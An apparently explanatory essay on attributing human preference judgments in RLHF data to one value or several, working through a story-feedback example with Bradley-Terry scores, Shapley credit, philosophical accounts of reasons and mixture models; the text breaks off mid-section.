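# Should One Human Judgment Be Attributed to Several Values at Once?

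## What a preference judgment records and what it leaves out

Developers of AI chatbots use preference judgments to teach their systems what people want. In each judgment, one person reads a prompt and two possible responses and picks the response that seems better. A developer uses many thousands of these judgments to fit a reward model, which gives higher scores to responses people prefer, and then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

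A value is a standard, such as honesty or kindness, that a person uses to judge one response better than another. Researchers who want to know what a chatbot has learned from people try to infer values from these judgments. This requires attributions, which are statements of which value or values a judgment came from, and to what degree. Researchers disagree, often without saying so, about whether to attribute each judgment to a single value or to several at once, including values that favor the rejected response.

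### How a choice becomes data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its early data. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. For a separate dataset, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers could mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The roughly 40 contractors who labelled data for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) agreed with each other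 about 73% of the time.

Interfaces have become more varied since then. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point and eight-point scales, buttons for ties, and thumbs up or down. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert adds that almost everyone still trains on pairs with two labels, "chosen" and "rejected". The "chosen" label marks only the better of the two responses, and both may be wrong.

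The record consists of a prompt, two responses and one label. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), datasets often include timestamps and sometimes a rater identifier, but usually nothing about the rater's workload or what the rater had read beforehand. Without the identifier, nobody can tell whether two conflicting labels came from one rater or two.

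The reason for the choice is usually missing too, though there are exceptions. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators for a written justification for each pair. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released 233,319 comparisons from five countries, 44% of them with explanations. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* goes further and has people name the features that mattered to them. For example, someone who says they picked a mushroom for its colour and shape may also be showing that they are indifferent to its weight.

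Developers who only want to predict choices have little incentive to collect such reasons. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a justification before its verdict, it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of how often a model ranks the better response first. The same set-up scored 90.0 when the model gave only a verdict. Written reasons are also an imperfect record of what moved the annotator. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used an automatic method to find the main differences within each pair of responses, then compared these with what annotators had written. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the differences, against 33% for differences drawn at random, so the agreement was well above chance but far from complete.

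A judgment can't record a preference if the candidate responses don't differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but if both candidate responses are secular, choosing between them can't reveal the difference. This happens often in practice. When the researchers sampled four responses to a prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, averaged over models, contained any response that expressed traditional values.

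### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers y to y′ at

Pr(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap brings the probability closer to 0 or 1. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities, so only the gap matters. A developer trains the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) averaged over the dataset.

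*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against reading the model as a claim that human values are literally a single number. The model is a convenient way to turn labels into something a computer can optimise. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no set of scores can reproduce people's actual choice probabilities, training settles on the scores that come closest, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. So a reward model training without trouble is not evidence that the people who supplied the labels judged on a single scale.

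Suppose a writer asks a chatbot whether a weak short story is ready to send out. Response P is a plain no, and response Q is warm and vague. For the person comparing them, P is ahead by 2 on honesty, behind by 1 on kindness and ahead by 0.5 on usefulness. If the three values count equally and add up, the total difference in score is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = +1.5. Since σ(1.5) is 0.82, the person would pick P about 82 times in 100.

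The dataset will contain the label "P chosen" but none of the numbers behind it. A pair in which P led by 0.5 on each of the three values would have the same total, the same probability and usually the same label, even though the values in that pair don't conflict.

Adding the values up assumes that people combine criteria linearly. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that when they do not, a linear analysis can be significantly wrong, including about which criteria matter most.

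### Three readings of the same choice

Suppose the person picks P. One reading is that honesty alone decided the choice, and P's cold tone played no part. *Hummer* (2024) applies a similar rule to a whole dataset, assigning each pair to the one dimension on which the two responses differ most. That rule would assign the story pair to honesty and leave out the fact that P is less kind.

A more cautious reader would agree that a single value decided the judgment but not claim to know which. If this reader starts out thinking the three values are equally likely, then after learning that P won, they should assign about 0.50 to honesty, 0.35 to usefulness and 0.15 to kindness. Kindness still gets 0.15 because, under the Bradley-Terry model, a person judging by kindness alone would pick P about 27% of the time.

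Or all three values contributed. Honesty and usefulness pushed towards P, kindness pushed towards Q, and P won on balance.

| Reading | Honesty | Kindness | Usefulness | What the numbers are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty decided it | 1 | 0 | 0 | the one cause |
| One value decided it, but which is uncertain | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 | probabilities, summing to 1 |
| All three contributed | +2 | −1 | +0.5 | contributions, summing to the score gap |

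In the middle row, "0.50 on honesty" means that the judgment had a single cause and there is a 50% chance that the cause was honesty. It does not mean that honesty supplied half of the judgment. In the bottom row, the judgment had several causes, and there may be no uncertainty about them.

If we knew everything about how the person decided, the probabilities in the middle row would become a 1 and two 0s. The contributions in the bottom row would stay the same, because all three were part of the decision. Contributions can also be negative, unlike probabilities, so the middle row cannot show that kindness counted against P.

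Single attribution credits each judgment to exactly one value, whether that value is known or estimated, and covers the top two rows. Shared attribution credits one judgment to several values, each with its own positive or negative contribution. The statistical methods for single attribution are mixture and mixed-membership models, while those for shared attribution are latent-factor models.

### Values, people, criteria and hidden classes

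Papers on preference data often conflate four things that must be distinguished to attribute a judgment carefully. A value is a standard that a person holds. The person is whoever made the judgment, and normally holds many values. A criterion is what the person is instructed to judge by, such as "choose the more harmful reply", and they can apply it faithfully without sharing it. A hidden class is a group that a statistical model infers from patterns in the data. It has no name until a researcher names it, and it may correspond to a value, a kind of person, a criterion, or nothing in particular.

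Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, combine most of this into a single variable called "hidden context". It covers anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the annotator is, which objective the instructions set, the day of the week, and plain error. Using one variable lets them prove that, with comparisons drawn evenly over all pairs, ordinary reward modelling ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others, whatever the hidden context consists of. But the variable is too coarse for attribution, because it doesn't separate a kind annotator from an instruction to reward kindness.

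Other work uses separate criteria to stand for different people. The UltraFeedback dataset rates each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, and *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) uses these ratings to construct "users" with divergent preferences. This is a fair way to test an algorithm, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone cares only about honesty. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They fit several reward functions to pooled judgments but do not claim that any of them represents an actual group, because infinitely many different mixtures of people would produce the same proportions.

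### Where plurality can lie

One judgment may reflect several values, as in the shared reading of the story example. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a tired user who asks for health advice. An annotator may want the answer to be accurate, to refer the user to a doctor and to keep the user calm. The best response depends on how the annotator ranks these aims, but the ranking isn't recorded with the choice.

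Plurality can also exist within one person over time. The same reader might choose P on Monday and Q on Friday when faced with a similar story. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) treats this separately from disagreement between people, and estimates that human consistency is probably no more than 0.9. This estimate is rough because few datasets record the same person answering the same question twice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that long stretches of distressing work change what raters reward. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

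Differences between people are much better documented. Most annotators in the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% lean toward paragraphs. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Much of this disagreement disappears before training starts. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair and discarded pairs where the verdicts lay far apart or cancelled out. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of what they removed was no doubt carelessness, but real differences of values would have been removed too.

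Finally, whole datasets can favor opposite behavior. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between chatbots, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowers a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers it by 14 points. Such conflicts may come from different instructions rather than from people holding different values. Bai and colleagues deliberately used different instructions to collect their helpfulness and harmlessness data, and reward models trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other.

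It can be hard to tell these cases apart using pooled labels alone. P would get an 82% share if everyone weighed honesty, kindness and usefulness in the way described above, if 82% of people always chose the honest response and 18% always chose the kind one, or if each person varied between the two in those proportions.

### What hangs on it for a developer

Suppose the developer can produce a response R that is as honest and useful as P but as kind as Q. If only honesty affects the choice, people should be indifferent between R and P, and the probability of choosing R is 0.50. If all three values contribute, R is ahead by 1 and the probability is σ(1), or 0.73. A developer who attributed the original choice to honesty alone would see no reason to train the chatbot towards R, and the chatbot might remain needlessly blunt.

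Movva and colleagues found that in the data from Zhang and colleagues, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. The examples suggest that annotators marked these responses down because sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts. Indifference to the environment is probably not the reason, since 75% of the annotators place themselves on the centre or left. A reward model that learns this penalty may apply it even to prompts where sustainability is central.

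Collecting more labels does not yield a neutral "human preference". According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the score from pooled comparisons depends on whom the developer sampled and how the training procedure combines their judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. These users vote down information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This helps most users slightly and greatly harms the few who need the information.

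The remedy depends on where the conflict comes from. If the instructions conflict, the developer can rewrite them. If people differ, the developer has to decide whose preferences count or build a chatbot that can serve more than one group. But if each person is torn between honesty and kindness within a single judgment, sorting users into a group that favors honesty and a group that favors kindness won't resolve the conflict, because people in both groups still have it.

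## What it means for a value to contribute to a judgment

Someone who traces a judgment to honesty might mean that the verdict would have been different without honesty (the counterfactual sense), that honesty supplied part of the gap between the two scores (the contribution sense), or that the person judging would cite honesty as a reason for the choice (the justification sense). These senses often agree, so they are easy to confuse, but they disagree in some ordinary cases.

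### The story example in each sense

In the story example, P (the plain no) leads Q (the warm, vague reply) by 2 on honesty and 0.5 on usefulness, and trails by 1 on kindness, for a total of +1.5. A value passes the counterfactual test if the person's choice changes when the difference on that value is set to 0, as though the person did not care about it. Without usefulness the total is +1, and without kindness it is +2.5, so the person still picks P in both cases. Without honesty the total is −0.5 and the person picks Q, so only honesty passes the test.

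That version of the test depends only on which response is preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks P with probability 0.82. This falls to 0.38 if we remove honesty and to 0.73 if we remove usefulness, and it rises to 0.92 if we remove kindness. So by the counterfactual test, only honesty contributes to the verdict, but all three values contribute to its probability.

In the contribution sense, all three values count, whether or not any of them changed the outcome. The numbers depend on Q as well as P, so if Q had been as cold as P, kindness would have contributed nothing. Philosophers have noticed the same thing about reasons for action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* defines the weight of a reason as how much it directly matters, and discusses a case from Frances Kamm. A person on the way to meet a friend passes a child in a burning building.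 They can save the child and suffer severe burns, keep the promise to the friend, or stand and watch. Avoiding burns is a weighty reason to stand and watch instead of saving the child, but it is no reason to stand and watch instead of meeting the friend, because the person avoids the burns either way.

In the justification sense, a value contributes to a judgment when the person takes it to favour the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which a well-informed, impartial observer would see as favouring an action, from motivating reasons, which the agent takes to favour the action and is guided by. Someone who picks P would probably cite honesty and might add usefulness. They would be unlikely to cite kindness, though they might concede that P was cold. This sense cannot replace the other two, because the reasons people state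 do not always accurately reflect what moved them.

### Two sufficient values, and a veto

Now suppose P also lists specific repairs to the story, so that it leads by 2 on usefulness as well as on honesty. It still trails by 1 on kindness, and the total is +3. P would still win by 1 if honesty or usefulness alone were removed, so neither value passes the counterfactual test. Yet P would lose if both were removed. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

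It would be odd to conclude that the verdict came from nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a similar failure. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed home, his colleague Hans would have done the same at the same time. If we ask only whether the victim would have died without Franz, we have to say that Franz merely allowed the death.

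John Mackie's account of causation fits the story better. For Mackie, a cause is a necessary part of some condition that is sufficient for the effect, even if other conditions would also have been sufficient. P leads on honesty and trails by only 1 on kindness, which together are enough for P to win. Without the lead on honesty, trailing by only 1 on kindness would not be enough. The same reasoning applies to usefulness, so both honesty and usefulness count as causes.

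In the Franz case, unlike in the story, Hans never acts. The equivalent would be a person who checks honesty first, finds a clear winner and stops reading. Usefulness would have settled the matter if honesty had not, but it played no part. The counterfactual test gives the same result for this person as for someone who added up both values, so it can't distinguish a value that contributed to the judgment from one that was only a backup.

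Vetoes are a problem for the contribution sense instead. Suppose the writer asks how to get an editor's attention. Response S offers shrewd advice and the editor's home address, while response T offers ordinary advice and no address. S leads by 3 on usefulness and 1 on kindness, but the person picks T because they will not accept any response that exposes a private address. Without privacy the person would have picked S, so privacy passes the counterfactual test, and it is surely the reason the person would give. But this verdict doesn't determine how much privacy contributed, because any number above 4 in T's favour would produce it. If the veto is absolute, no finite number works for every pair of responses, because a large enough advantage in usefulness would outweigh it.

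| Case | Counterfactual | Contribution | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story pair | Honesty | Honesty +2, usefulness +0.5, kindness −1 | Honesty, perhaps usefulness |
| P also lists repairs | No single value | Honesty +2, usefulness +2, kindness −1 | Honesty, usefulness or both |
| S reveals a home address | Privacy | No finite number for privacy | Privacy |

### Dividing the credit for a verdict

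The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members, is one way to repair the counterfactual test. Instead of removing each value once from the full set, this method starts with no values, adds them one at a time, and averages the change each value makes over every possible order.

For the original story pair, the verdict is 1 if the running total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Three values can be added to the total in six orders.

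| Order of arrival | Honesty | Kindness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, kindness, usefulness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Honesty, usefulness, kindness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kindness, honesty, usefulness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kindness, usefulness, honesty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Usefulness, honesty, kindness | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Usefulness, kindness, honesty | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |

In the last of these orders, usefulness brings the total to 0.5, which is enough for P to win. Kindness then lowers it to −0.5, so P loses. Honesty raises it to 1.5, and P wins again. The averages sum to 1, which is the verdict to be explained.

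The raw contributions are +2 for honesty, −1 for kindness and +0.5 for usefulness. In size, kindness counts for twice as much as usefulness in the raw figures but half as much in the Shapley figures, because the verdict depends only on which side of zero the total falls. Adding kindness lowers P by a full point in every order, but in five of the six the total does not cross zero, so the verdict does not change.

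Kindness looks negligible because the verdict is all-or-nothing, not because of the averaging. Applying the same procedure to the total score gives exactly +2 for honesty, −1 for kindness and +0.5 for usefulness, because each value adds the same amount regardless of the order in which the values are added. Applying it to the Bradley-Terry probability gives +0.401, −0.178 and +0.095, which are in roughly the same proportions. These add up to the rise from 0.500, where the person is indifferent, to 0.818.

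In the overdetermined case, the verdict-level calculation gives honesty and usefulness 1/2 each, which is a clear improvement on giving neither any credit. Kindness gets 0 because P wins whenever honesty or usefulness is counted. In the home-address case, privacy gets the full credit of 1. But it would also get 1 if it were an ordinary value with a weight of 5, since T would then win by 5 − 3 − 1 = 1. A veto and a heavy weight give the same result here, and only a pair with a larger advantage on the other side could distinguish them.

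The verdict-level figures better explain why the dataset's label is P. But a developer usually wants to know what the person would choose from a different pair, and the raw contributions are better for that. The developer could not tell from a share of −1/6 for kindness how much the person would gain from a reply as honest as P and as kind as Q.

### The argument for shared attribution

The case for crediting a judgment to several values has a simple form:

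1. Many verdicts depend on several considerations.
2. An attribution should record what a verdict depended on.
3. So we should attribute many verdicts to several values.

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, gives the classic defence of the claim that verdicts depend on several considerations. Ross lists prima facie duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it our actual duty if it were not also of another morally significant kind. Whether it is our actual duty depends on all the morally significant kinds it belongs to. Ross thinks several prima facie duties often support the same act. For example, he thinks the duty to obey the law arises partly from gratitude for what one's country has provided, partly from an implicit promise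 made by living there, and partly from the good that laws do.

Duties can also conflict, and the overridden duty still matters. A person who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve someone's distress still feels compunction, and still owes the person they promised something to make up for it. Ross compares this to a body under several forces. Gravity gives the body a tendency to move one way, but its actual movement depends on all the forces together. Ross points out that the comparison is limited, because a prima facie duty, unlike a force, is not a cause. A negative contribution is meant to record something similar, that kindness still favoured Q even though the overall judgment was for P.

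A monist, who believes that only one thing ultimately matters, would dispute this. If the right act is always the one that produces the most good, every sound verdict depends on a single consideration. Ross answers with a case in which keeping a promise would bring 1,000 units of good to one person and breaking it would bring 1,001 to another. Few people would think it obvious that they should break the promise. Monism is also a theory of what makes acts right, so even if it were true, annotators might still judge by honesty and kindness separately.

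The same reply applies to Ross, who is also writing about what makes acts right, not how people arrive at verdicts. His account of how people decide helps the argument less than one might expect, since he says an ordinary person who keeps a promise thinks of the promise, "that and, usually, nothing more." So the book supports the view that several considerations bear on most choices, but how often several of them move the person choosing is a matter for psychology.

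Ross also gives no numbers. On his account, no principle takes us from the separate duties to the overall verdict. We judge it much as we judge the beauty of a poem, without calculating it from particular merits and defects. A defender of shared attribution can accept this. The +2 and −1 in the story describe how one person weighs honesty and kindness, and we can estimate them from choices without deriving them from moral principles.

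A developer who wants only to predict the next label does not need an attribution to record what the verdict depended on. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) gives a reason to record it anyway. A label does not show how the annotator balanced one principle against another, so developers may describe a system as aligned with a list of principles when the judgments in its training data repeatedly overrode some of them. An attribution that names only the winning value would not reveal this.

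The argument also works only if "depend" means the same thing in both premises. For the story, it works in the contribution sense but not in the strict counterfactual sense, where the verdict depended on honesty alone. Several values would matter in the strict sense only if the call were closer. If P led by only 0.8 on honesty, the total would be 0.3, and removing either honesty or usefulness would change the choice to Q. Low agreement between annotators may suggest that close calls are common, but carelessness or differing values would also lower agreement. The argument is therefore stronger when applied to contributions, or to changes in probability, than to the verdict alone.

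### When considerations interact

The word "contribute" suggests that each value has its own share in a judgment, which we could measure separately and add to the rest. Kagan (1988) attacked this assumption in *The additive fallacy*. He was criticizing a common style of argument, whose best-known example comes from James Rachels. Rachels imagines one man who drowns his young cousin in the bath and another who finds his cousin already drowning and does nothing. Their behavior seems equally bad, so Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

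As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kagan replies that one could describe another pair of cases, also alike except that one is a killing, in which the killing seems far worse. If each pair proves something about killing in general, the two conclusions contradict each other. Kagan also asks why the factors should add up, when they might just as well multiply.

Researchers who study preference data can make the same mistake. Suppose someone rewrites answers to factual questions in a warmer tone, finds that people's choices do not change, and concludes that people don't value kindness. Tone may still matter a great deal when a writer asks about a story.

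Multiplying ratings is mostly compatible with treating a judgment as a sum of contributions. If a response's quality is the product of several positive ratings, the logarithm of its quality is the sum of their logarithms. The exception is a rating of zero, which acts as a veto because it makes the product zero whatever the other ratings are, and no finite contribution to the sum can represent that.

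Other interactions cannot be removed by changing the scale. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* discusses an example from John Horty in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but are less of a deterrent together because rain makes the heat more bearable. Suppose a person ought to run when it is both hot and raining or neither, and ought not to run otherwise. Give heat weight a and rain weight b, and count each as +1 when present and −1 when absent. The person ought not to run in dry heat, so a − b must be below zero. They also ought not to run in cool rain, so b − a must be below zero. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no weights work.

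A defender of adding can answer that we should weigh discomfort instead of heat and rain, since the weather matters only through its effect on discomfort. This reply applies fairly well to chatbots. Bluntness and warmth are features of a response, and they may interact even if the values they serve combine by addition. Keeling doubts that such replies can defend the additive model in general. With the same +1 and −1 scoring, a rule that counts a tie in favour can represent two reasons that are each sufficient, but not two that are sufficient only together. A rule that requires a strict majority of weight can represent the second case but not the first.

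Several values can contribute to a judgment even if they interact. Suppose a response scores 0 if it is neither honest nor warm, 1 if it is only honest, 0 if it is only warm, and 3 if it is both. Warmth adds nothing without honesty and 2 points with it. The Shapley calculation gives honesty 2 and warmth 1, splitting the joint bonus of 2 equally. Kagan would be right to say that neither figure is what the value contributes by itself, but crediting all 3 points to honesty would be a worse description. An accurate record would list 1 for honesty, 0 for warmth and 2 for the combination, which still attributes the score to both values.

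### When context changes the reason

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan and doubts that a consideration has any fixed direction. His view, known as holism about reasons, is that something that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour is often a reason to make it. An appreciative audience enables this reason, and a gloomy mood that needs lifting intensifies it. If the remark would also be offensive, that may defeat the reason, so that the humour no longer counts at all.

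The same could be true of kindness. P's coldness might not count against it if the writer had said "don't spare my feelings", and might count twice as much if the writer had just lost a job.

Holism doesn't affect the attribution of a single judgment, because kindness contributed −1 on this occasion whatever it does on others. It causes trouble when a developer applies the −1 from one judgment to the next, as any model with fixed weights must do. It is also unclear how to treat the writer's request, which isn't a value and contributes nothing to the total but can change the verdict, and so passes the counterfactual test. Philosophers sort such facts into conditions, which switch a reason on or off, and modifiers, which strengthen or weaken it. An attribution that omits them will be accurate for the judgment it describes but hard to reuse for others.

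Some philosophers, including Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz, would include these facts in the reason itself. The full reason against P would then be that it is cold towards someone who has not asked for bluntness. Such complete reasons need not count in favour in one case and against in another. But the more detail they include, the less often the same one recurs, and a model can learn little from a value that appears once. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, also objects that Dancy's examples are not of ultimate reasons, and argues that the suffering of a non-rational being always counts against an act.

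Selim Berker raises a different objection, which applies to anyone who speaks of contributions. Particularists such as Dancy say that a reason "counts in favour" of an act, but deny that any finite rule leads from the reasons to the verdict. Berker argues that without such a rule it is hard to see what counting in favour means. The "−1" in the story has a clear meaning because it is part of a rule, which adds the differences and applies the logistic function to the sum. A researcher who gives up that rule needs another before assigning shares.

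### When one value rules out another

In all of these examples, the losing value still played a part in the judgment. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz described exclusionary reasons, which prevent this. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act for some other reason. Raz's example is Colin, who has promised his wife to decide about their son's schooling only on the basis of the son's interests. An expensive school might force Colin to give up a plan to leave work and write a book. That is a good reason against the school, and it may be a strong one, but the promise excludes it without being weighed against it.

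Annotators are often in Colin's position. If the instructions tell them to judge accuracy and ignore tone, a careful annotator may notice that P is cold and set this aside. Kindness then contributes 0 instead of −1, although the label is the same. The difference would show if P led by only 0.5 on honesty and was level on usefulness. Someone who weighed kindness at −1 would then switch to Q, while someone who had excluded it would stay with P. The two may also feel differently about choosing P. Someone who weighed kindness but found it outweighed would probably have liked P to be gentler, much as Ross's promise-breaker has something to regret. If kindness was properly excluded, that wish need not play any part in the choice.

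Exclusion also differs from a veto. The veto on home addresses determined the verdict by itself, while an instruction to ignore tone only removes tone from consideration, so the verdict depends on the remaining values.

When exclusion leaves only one value to consider, attributing the judgment to that value alone is correct. This limits the argument for shared attribution but doesn't refute it, because the argument concerns many verdicts, not all. How many verdicts the limit affects is disputed. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* argues that exclusion has at most a small role in practical reasoning, and that outweighing and disabling can account for most of what exclusion is meant to explain. A developer can't settle that dispute but can check the instructions, where an exclusion is most likely to be written down.

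### Is attribution only a modelling convenience?

A sceptic might grant all of this and still regard the shares as a mere accounting convention. People choose between whole responses. If two ways of dividing a score among values give every response the same total, no choice could be evidence for one division over the other, so asking which is right seems pointless.

In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) develops a version of this thought in reply to Kagan. Brown agrees that it is a fallacy to add the values of overlapping parts, because this counts the overlap twice. In the extreme case, adding something to itself gives v(X) = 2v(X), so every value would have to be zero. But if we avoid double-counting, almost any assignment of values to wholes has an additive counterpart that gives the wholes the same values. Whether value is additive then matters only if some of the parts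 can exist on their own, as a bicycle's pedal can. The honesty of a response seems more like the bicycle's redness, which can't exist on its own, because honesty of this kind occurs only in responses.

Part of attribution seems to be a choice about presentation. If a response scores 3 for being both honest and warm, one researcher might record 1 for honesty, 0 for warmth and 2 for the combination, while another uses the Shapley figures, 2 for honesty and 1 for warmth. If they agree on the scores of all four possible responses, they differ only in how they present the 2-point bonus for the combination. Anyone who publishes such shares ought to state the rule that produced them.

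But the sceptic's point does not apply to the choice between one value and several. The two readings predict different choices here, as they did for the reply that was as honest as P and as kind as Q. On the scores above, people would choose the honest, warm response over the merely honest one about 88% of the time if both values contribute, but only half the time if honesty alone does.

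## Mixture and mixed-membership models: one hidden value behind each judgment

A developer who has ratings of both responses on every value can attribute a judgment to the value on which the chosen response has the largest lead, without using a statistical model. Most preference data lacks these ratings, so a model has to infer the deciding value from the choices.

### Sending each pair to one value

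Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, apply the rating rule to UltraFeedback, in which an AI model rates each response from 1 to 5 on four values. For each value, they subtract the rejected response's rating from the chosen one's. They assign the pair to the value with the largest positive gap and drop it if no gap is positive. Ties go to helpfulness first, then honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Of the 37,663 remaining pairs, 14,169 went to helpfulness and 5,749 to truthfulness. The tie-breaking order may explain part of that difference, since ties are likely on a five-point scale. Kim and Lee then cut each value's group to 5,457 pairs.

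The method trains one "expert" per group, each a small set of extra parameters added to a chatbot. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It then merges the four experts and trains the merged model on data for all four values.

Some pairs count for more than others in training an expert. If g is the gap on the assigned value, the weight of a pair is

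w = (g / average g) × (1 + γ · max(e, 0)), where e = g − (average gap on the other values).

Kim and Lee call e the exclusivity score and set γ to 1. They want to emphasize pairs that are specific to one value. But e also rises when other values favor the other response. The rule assigns the story pair to honesty, where P leads by 2. The gaps on usefulness (0.5) and kindness (−1) average −0.25, so e is 2 − (−0.25) = 2.25.

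| P's lead on kindness | Average of the other gaps | Exclusivity score | Factor 1 + e |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the story pair) | −0.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| +1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

The middle row is the purest case of honesty, because kindness doesn't distinguish the responses. Yet the story pair gets a higher score, and counts 44% more than a pair in which kindness agrees with honesty. Averaging the absolute sizes of the other gaps would fix this by giving the three rows scores of 1.25, 1.75 and 1.25.

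It is unclear how many conflicted pairs reach the experts. *MAPES* says in one passage that the researchers removed pairs whose chosen response had a lower value score than the rejected one. If they checked each value separately, no pair with an opposing value remained and the flaw is harmless. In a fuller description, with counts from the released code, the filter requires only that the overall preference favour the chosen response, which would allow conflicted pairs to remain.

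Kim and Lee tested their method on four chatbots with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five benchmarks of instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. The method produced the highest average score for all four, beating ordinary DPO by 3.3 to 6.7 points and the best rival method by 1.7 to 3.6. Some individual scores fell, mostly on instruction following. Most of the questions in the truthfulness test (576 of 817) also appear in the training pool, but this affects every method compared, and one chatbot scored about as well on the remaining questions.

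Kim and Lee also replaced parts of the method one at a time on a 7-billion-parameter chatbot.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 49.02 |
| Every pair weighted equally | 47.20 |
| One expert for all four values | 46.04 |
| Pairs assigned to values at random | 45.25 |
| Ordinary DPO | 42.28 |

Random assignment lowers performance by almost 4 points, so the ratings carry useful information about where a pair belongs. The weighting adds nearly 2 points, though this control does not separate the effect of the exclusivity score from the effect of the gap's size.

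None of these controls compares single attribution with shared attribution. That comparison would need a version in which one pair trains several experts, with a negative weight for any value that opposed the verdict. The closest alternative is MODPO, which trains one model with a margin for each value and averaged 42.65. But MODPO also lacks the separate experts and the merging, so their absence could explain the difference in scores.

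### Options written to serve one value

Another way to make attribution easy is to write the options so that each serves a single value. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, built their Value Conflict Dilemma dataset this way. They had a language model write everyday dilemmas with two to five options and label each option with one side of a pair, such as risk-taking and risk-averse, or competitive and collaborative. They told the model to make every option reasonable and not to mention the preference in the question. People who checked 200 of the scenarios agreed with over 98% of the labels and confirmed that nearly every option fell on only one side.

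These labels are useful for training. A 3-billion-parameter chatbot trained on only one side of each pair picked a fitting option 85% of the time when asked for that side, but 35% when asked for the other. Training on both sides of the same dilemma raised these figures to 88% and 82%.

However, the labels describe the options, not people's reasons for choosing them. Someone might pick a "collaborative" option because it is kind or because it is less risky. The check that each option falls on only one side of its own pair doesn't cover the other pairs.

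### Estimating the hidden value

A mixture model treats the deciding value as a hidden class. Each class c has its own scores, r_c, and a weight, α_c, which is the proportion of judgments that it decides. The weights sum to 1, and the probability of preferring y to y′ is

Pr(y preferred to y′) = Σ_c α_c · σ(r_c(x, y) − r_c(x, y′)).

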